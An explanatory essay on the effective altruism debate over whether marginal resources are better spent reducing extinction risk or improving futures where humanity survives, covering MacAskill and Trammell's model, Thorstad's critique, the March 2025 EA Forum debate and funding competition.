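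MacAskill also expects later risk to fall. He quoted a comment by the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Rich societies could protect themselves from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases. Settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. Aligned AI could block misaligned AI and enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

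Shulman's argument doesn't require certainty that any of this will happen. Suppose there is a 50% chance that risk falls almost to zero next century and a 50% chance that it stays at 20% per century for ever. The chance of surviving ten centuries is then about 55%, and it levels off near 50% after that, because almost all the surviving worlds are ones where the risk fell. To conclude that humanity's expected future is short, one would have to be more than 99% sure that civilisation will never become safe.

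The philosopher David Thorstad is more doubtful. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that longtermists often confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over a very long time. Bostrom had estimated the value of lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, in a scenario where humanity could live on Earth for another billion years. Thorstad points out that for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting so long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, so this seemingly minute change would require cutting the risk per century by a factor of about 100,000.

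High risk in later centuries also makes preventing a catastrophe now less valuable. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to complete four more centuries. Eliminating only this century's risk raises that to five.

Thorstad applied this reasoning to a proposal to spend $250 billion on reducing biological risk by 1%. The original estimate, under one model, was a cost of $18–50 per future year of life. Thorstad recalculated it with a total existential risk of 20% per century and got $7,100–20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. With a total risk of 1% per century, the original estimate barely changed.

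So the more dangerous someone thinks the coming centuries will be, the less they should give up to survive this one, unless they expect the danger to pass. Thorstad has argued elsewhere that the evidence for such a fall in risk is weak, at least when the case for it doesn't appeal to AI. Some of Shulman's reasons do appeal to AI, so the two disagree partly about whether AI can make civilisation permanently safe.

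Thorstad's doubts weaken longtermism as a whole more than they weaken MacAskill's ranking. If the future is short, many improvements to flourishing would lose value too. Some would lose more than preventing extinction would, because rules for distant galaxies might bring no benefit for thousands of years, while preventing extinction helps the next generation.

### What a rescued world is worth

MacAskill and Trammell base their discount for rescued worlds on an example with two equally likely worlds. The well-run world has an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, while the badly run world has an F of 1% and a 38% risk. Nearly all the catastrophes we might avert are in the badly run world, so the expected F after a rescue is only 1.9%.

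On these numbers, perfecting flourishing in both worlds would gain about 185 times as much as removing all the risk, compared with 36 times in the standard example. However, the discount assumes that safety work removes the same *share* of the risk in both worlds, so most of the risk it removes is in the badly run one. If the work instead lowered the risk by one percentage point in each world, the expected F of the futures it saved would still be 10%. That could happen if badly run governments and companies ignored most safety research.

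A commenter called Larks doubted that dangerous worlds are worse. Competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous, but it has also driven much of humanity's progress. A world under a single all-powerful government might be more likely to survive but less likely to flourish.

MacAskill accepted the historical point, with some caveats, but doubted that it would hold after the arrival of advanced AI. Liberal societies have done well partly because they are good at science and economic growth, and he expected that advantage to disappear once every society can develop quickly. He also noted that if a good future requires many things to go right together, a single decision-maker might have better odds of a near-best outcome. Suppose five things must go right, each with an independent 50% chance. All five go right about 3% of the time. A ruler who gets either everything right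 or everything wrong would succeed half the time. Real rulers are rarely so consistent. MacAskill said he felt torn but still leaned towards decentralisation.

JackM argued that the comparison should be with worlds that achieve existential security, since averting one disaster doesn't make a civilisation safe. He thought reaching security would probably take a lot of cooperation, which is a good sign for flourishing, but conceded that a surveillance state might also achieve security.

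West objected that his own estimate of the risk depends largely on technical questions, such as how hard alignment is and whether AI will rapidly improve its own software. The answers have little to do with whether a society is wise or just, so even a well-run world might face a hard alignment problem.

MacAskill replied that we should consider only the worlds where our work made the difference. Alignment must be possible in those worlds, because the work succeeded. But nobody else had done what was necessary, even though everyone's life was at stake, and he thought a world like that was probably "pretty messed up".

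His reply gives a reason to expect some discount, but its size depends on how strongly risk correlates with bad government. If West is mostly right, the two worlds in the example should face more similar risks, say 15% in the well-run world and 25% in the badly run one. The average risk is still 20%, but the expected F after a rescue is 7.75% instead of 1.9%, so a rescue keeps more than three-quarters of the value that the simple model gives it.

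## Whether the two priorities compete for money and people

MacAskill's ratios compare the sizes of two problems, but a donor needs to know what one more dollar would achieve. Effective altruists usually estimate this by multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness. Here, tractability is the share of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. The more neglected a problem is, the larger the percentage increase a given sum provides. A million dollars doubles the budget of a field that has one million but adds only 1% to a field that has a hundred million.

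In Forethought's supplement, MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing has about 100 times the scale of survival, is 10–100 times more neglected, and is 10–100 times less tractable. Combined, these estimates favour flourishing by a factor of between 10 (100 × 10 ÷ 100) and 1,000 (100 × 100 ÷ 10). They think neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out, which leaves flourishing ahead by a factor of about 100, but their stated conclusion is far more cautious. They call the neglectedness figure a rough guess and tractability the least certain of the three.

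On their estimate of scale, the ranking reverses only if flourishing is more than 1,000 times less tractable than survival, even if it is just 10 times more neglected. The threshold is much lower for people who see a smaller difference in scale:

| Assumption about scale | Scale ratio | Tractability gap that reverses the ranking, if flourishing is 10 times more neglected | The same, if it is 100 times more neglected |
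|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Trammell's overall guess | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| S = 80%, F = 10% | 36 | 360 | 3,600 |
| S = 50%, F = 10% | 9 | 90 | 900 |
| S = 65%, F = 50% | 1.9 | 19 | 190 |

MacAskill and Trammell consider a gap of 100 possible. A gap that large would therefore be enough for some people who think the chance of catastrophe is about 50% to put survival first.

They doubt the gap could be much larger. Suppose each doubling of resources solves a tenth of a typical problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make the same progress. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, but large, neglected problems are rarely that easy. So problems that people can make any progress on usually differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100.

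### Whether anyone can steer the distant future

This reasoning assumes that extra work improves the outcome. David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risk, doubts that extra work on flourishing would. He explained why in a post for an online debate in March 2025, which is listed on the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) page.

Manheim argued that we know the most plausible sources of existential risk and have at least some ways to reduce them, if only by not creating the dangers ourselves. Once we assume survival, though, we face an open-ended set of poorly explored futures, and no single intervention would improve them all. Most interventions would probably help in some plausible futures and do harm in others, and we are unlikely to know the odds. We also have little historical evidence about how to guide a civilisation over thousands of years. He accepted that flourishing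 is the more neglected problem.

Uncertainty about whether a project helps or harms can reduce its tractability more than difficulty does. Suppose a project improves the future in 55% of cases and makes it worse by the same amount in the other 45%. On average, it achieves a tenth of what it would if it were certain to help. If it helps in 50.5% of cases, it achieves a hundredth, and at 50% it achieves nothing. Survival work can backfire too, as the world-government example showed, but MacAskill has conceded that any particular attempt to promote flourishing might be far from robust.

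One reader answered Manheim with examples of people deliberately improving the future, including the campaigns that abolished slavery, won women the vote and banned poison gas in war. The reader noted that these campaigns mostly worked by changing the laws and customs of their own time. They are better evidence for work that helps someone soon, perhaps rules for the treatment of digital minds, than for plans about the distant future.

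The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised a related worry in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion that Toby Tremlett organised for the forum. Extinction is permanent, but better values and institutions may not last unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. He argued that AI could enforce institutions indefinitely or keep a ruler alive, and that groups that settle star systems might be able to defend them against all newcomers. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

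Suppose the effect of a reform halves every 20 years until a lock-in makes whatever is left permanent. If the lock-in comes in 10 years, about 70% of the effect remains, but if it comes in 100 years, only 3% does. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have reason to worry less that their work will fade and more that it will come too late.

### Whether a new field can mature in time

MacAskill and Trammell's main reason for optimism is that AI safety once looked intractable too. A decade ago, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were almost the only places to work on preventing AI takeover or to donate. Then researchers clarified the problem, progress in machine learning gave them new things to try, and people founded organisations that could absorb money and staff. Dozens now exist. MacAskill says he was very sceptical early on and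 turned out to be wrong.

This is good evidence that a speculative field can grow, but weaker evidence that growth brings results, because nobody has measured how far those dozens of organisations have lowered the risk. AI safety is also only one success, and other fields that looked hopeless may have stayed that way.

The supplement recommends starting as AI-safety researchers did, with "baby" versions of the problem that they could study in existing systems. For example, people can already work out what values to give today's AI models, or how AI should influence what people believe. Governments will soon have to decide who owns the minerals in asteroids, and their decision may set a precedent for distant stars. Sensible proposals on such subjects may meet little opposition while hardly anyone cares about them.

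Survival work still has some practical advantages. One company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research without anyone else's agreement. Rights for AI systems or rules for space usually require legislation, and often international treaties, so advocates have to persuade many people who don't share their concern.

MacAskill and Trammell also acknowledge that work on flourishing may not produce results in time. The field of AI safety took many years to develop, and superintelligence might arrive before a field that starts now has matured. They think work in the most neglected areas looks comparatively better if artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) is at least three years away. They published that judgement in August 2025, so much of the three years has already passed.

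Some problems will arise late in the transition to advanced AI, such as governing distant space. Advocates of early work on these problems often heavily discount its value, because AI systems will eventually do much of the work and early efforts are more likely to prove irrelevant. But they argue that the expected value can be very high even after a 90% discount, and that some opportunities to act will be lost early.

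In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), where people explained their votes in the forum debate, Zach Stein-Perlman was optimistic about the very best research on improving the future, but expected most of the extra work people would actually do to be confused or doomed. He thought this was less true of AI safety. If he is right, an exceptional researcher with a good idea might reasonably choose to work on improving the future, while a donor who can't tell good proposals from bad ones should be more careful about funding it.

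### Whether fear of death will pay for survival

MacAskill expects survival to become less neglected because most people badly want to stay alive. When the US government weighs safety measures, it values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country. MacAskill doesn't expect them to spend close to that much, but he thinks clear warning signs would lead them to spend some of it.

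In the symposium, Tremlett objected that officials designed the $10 million figure for much smaller trade-offs. Christopher Clay added that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease.

The AI-safety researcher Rohin Shah made a broader objection in the discussion of Forethought's announcement. MacAskill had written that existential risk could be high only if there were "some truly major failure of rationality". Shah replied that such failures are normal whenever a problem requires even modest foresight. Ageing, for example, has killed almost everyone who survived other causes of death, yet people spend more on their local sports teams than on anti-ageing research.

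MacAskill answered that people will go to great lengths to avoid dying in the next ten years, and almost never do anything they know has a 5% chance of killing them. For the risk to be high, he argued, many politicians and AI-company employees would have to fail catastrophically to protect themselves. David Mathers pointed out that the risk might be high even without such widespread failure. A company that stops dangerous work cannot stop its rivals, so each may carry on even though all would be safer if everybody stopped. One overconfident leader could also be enough, as could one person willing to gamble their life on controlling superintelligence first.

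Shah's reply weakens MacAskill's forecast more than his view of the present. Survival can already be better funded than improving the future, even if fear never brings in nearly as much money as it should. But if the money does come, but late, an extra dollar for survival achieves the most in the years before it arrives.

How neglected flourishing looks also depends on what counts as working on it. One voter in the debate noted that environmentalists, libertarians and almost every other political movement want to improve the future. Derek Shiller replied that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years. MacAskill and Trammell similarly distinguish the many people who worry about autocracy from the few who study how to prevent military coups that use AI.

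Some work on improving the future might also attract opponents as it grows. Ozzie Gooen warned that if utilitarians capture 5% more of the universe for their own aims, everyone else gets 5% less.

### The forum's attempt to vote on it

The Effective Altruism Forum held its debate from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users voted on whether extra effort "on the margin" is better used for "reducing the chance of our extinction" than for "increasing the value of futures where we survive" (Tremlett 2025, *Announcing*). "On the margin" meant that voters should ask where the next talented person or funder with no preference would do the most good. Users voted by placing their avatars on a front-page banner, along a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They could add a comment and change their vote during the week.

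The organisers' round-up, *Best of*, presents the final vote as a picture, with no count or average in the text. In the comments, several people who favoured work on preventing extinction cited tractability. A voter called Buck thought that increasing the value of good futures was probably more important but "much less tractable", and another called Linch gave tractability as the main reason. Commenting was optional, so we can't infer the overall vote from the comments.

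Even an exact result would be hard to interpret. The organisers defined "our extinction" as the end of all intelligent life from Earth, which could include AI. If AI killed every human but built a lasting civilisation, that would not count as extinction. MacAskill warned on the EA Forum that most AI-safety work would therefore count as improving the future, whereas his own S × F model counts the same work mainly as survival.

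Voters handled this differently, so two people with the same priorities could have voted in opposite directions. Owen Cotton-Barratt voted against the statement while arguing that existential risk from AI deserves the most attention. William Kiely disliked the definition, so he ignored it and voted in favour.

Tremlett had also told voters to treat the two aims as mutually exclusive. Otherwise, people who thought preventing extinction was the best way to improve the future would have had to vote as if they were neutral. Dan Keys objected that the same work might be best for both aims. A serious car crash, for example, is worth avoiding both because it might kill you and because it might make the rest of your life worse.

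In *jackva's quick takes*, the forum user jackva questioned whether the debate was worth having. jackva argued that few projects predictably serve one aim and not the other, so settling the question would change little, and that a public argument about trading extinction against other losses could drive away potential allies. Tremlett thought Forethought would disagree that so few projects serve only one aim.

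### Which work serves which aim

Concrete projects fall into three rough groups, if survival has MacAskill's meaning and includes avoiding a takeover by AI with worthless goals:

| Main benefit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Both aims | Choosing what values to give AI; preventing AI-enabled coups; using AI to improve reasoning and decisions |
| Mostly survival | Research to stop AI systems from seizing control; stockpiles of protective equipment; ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs |
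| Mostly flourishing | Governance of distant space; legal rights for digital minds |

Good values in an AI system could help whether or not humans keep control of it. MacAskill and Tom Davidson published two papers on AI character and behaviour in March 2026. But Tremlett doubts that developers can reliably shape a superintelligence's values, and he knows of no uncontroversial value to give it beyond those that basic control already requires.

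Preventing coups also serves both aims. Stefan Torges of Forethought wrote in November 2026 about how control of sufficiently powerful AI could let one person or a small group take over. In MacAskill's model, preventing a coup counts as survival work only if the resulting dictatorship would leave the future almost worthless. But the work itself would be much the same however bad the dictatorship would be.

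Research on governing distant space is easier to classify as work on improving the future. In October 2026, Forethought researchers asked whether the first group to move into space could lock everyone else out. The answer could affect who controls most of the future's resources, but it would do little to reduce this century's risk of pandemics or AI takeover.

A small side effect on flourishing can greatly change the value of a safety project. If S is 80% and F is 10%, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to the expected value of the future, and so does raising F by one-eighth of a point. If a project did both, half its value would come from flourishing, even if its staff never thought about flourishing. If it raised S by one point but lowered F by one-eighth of a point, the two effects would almost exactly cancel out.

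Giving digital minds legal rights could bring the two priorities into direct conflict. If such minds can suffer, rights might protect a vast number of them from harm. But Ben West noted that humans would be so outnumbered that they might lose power immediately. MacAskill expects digital beings to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one in our solar system alone, partly because the Sun produces two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

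JackM replied that a world full of happy digital beings could flourish even if humans no longer controlled it. MacAskill's model is consistent with this view, because disempowerment counts as a catastrophe only if the resulting future is almost worthless. But if the digital beings had no experiences, humans might have given up control for nothing. Laws against cruelty to digital minds would carry less of this risk than giving them votes or property rights, so it may be possible to protect them before deciding whether to share power with them.

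### Where the money and people come from

Budgets could help settle how neglected each aim is, but there seem to be no published figures that split the main funders' 2025 and 2026 spending between the two. These funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and newer donors who made their money in AI. MacAskill and Trammell give no dollar amounts to support their estimate that flourishing is 10–100 times more neglected. A funder's total for AI safety wouldn't show the split either, because it could include work on AI values or coups that serves both aims.

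If work on survival gets roughly 10–100 times the resources that work on flourishing gets, moving 1% of the survival resources to flourishing would increase the resources for flourishing by about 10–100%. The two aims would still compete, but work on survival would lose very little.

MacAskill and Trammell also claimed that Open Philanthropy would want to fund work on AI takeover and pandemics, but not work in many areas related to flourishing. They didn't name the areas or any rejected proposals, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. It is most plausible for subjects such as distant space, which have little to do with survival. But even a foundation that cared only about preventing AI takeover might pay for research on AI values.

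If the claim is true, much of the largest funder's money was never available for flourishing, so the two priorities compete mainly for other donors' money. An independent donor who considers them equally important then has a reason to choose flourishing, because survival already has a wealthy funder.

Competition for people may be milder, since the two aims often need different skills. MacAskill and Trammell think flourishing work suits generalist researchers who are comfortable in a messy field and take unusual ethical ideas seriously. An engineer who tests AI systems might have little to contribute to space law, whereas a policy researcher could plausibly work on either aim. It's often hard to contribute to such a new field, so they advise many people to build skills or savings first.

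Independent donors may soon have much more to give. *In nearly 2 decades of leading philanthropy at the Milken Institute* (Stevens, 2026) compares the coming increase in philanthropy to a tidal wave, and *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) discusses the new wealth at the AI company Anthropic. These gifts are only expected, though, and donors may spend the money on neither priority.

On Forethought's podcast in October 2026, MacAskill and Mia Taylor discussed how to use philanthropic money during and after an intelligence explosion, in which AI would rapidly speed up its own development. They considered spending it on AI labour and argued that wealthy donors should consider handing off much of their giving to others.

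Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, another podcast episode, suggests fields where donors could fund research done by AI. Some, such as biodefence, information security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI systems), mainly help with survival. Others, such as population ethics and the theory of how groups should make decisions, have more to do with flourishing. If AI could do this research well, a shortage of trained people would matter less, and the two aims would compete mainly for money and computing power.

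Donors could then spend on survival now and save for flourishing until AI labour is cheap. According to the episode's notes, the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that the argument could fail if philanthropists can improve only through slow, real-world experience, which extra thinking can't speed up.

Donors who save money for flourishing also risk spending it after the most important decisions have been made. In the forum debate, Robi Rahman favoured work on survival for now because there would be more time to improve the future later. But he acknowledged that superintelligence might determine society's values in the same early period in which it threatens extinction.
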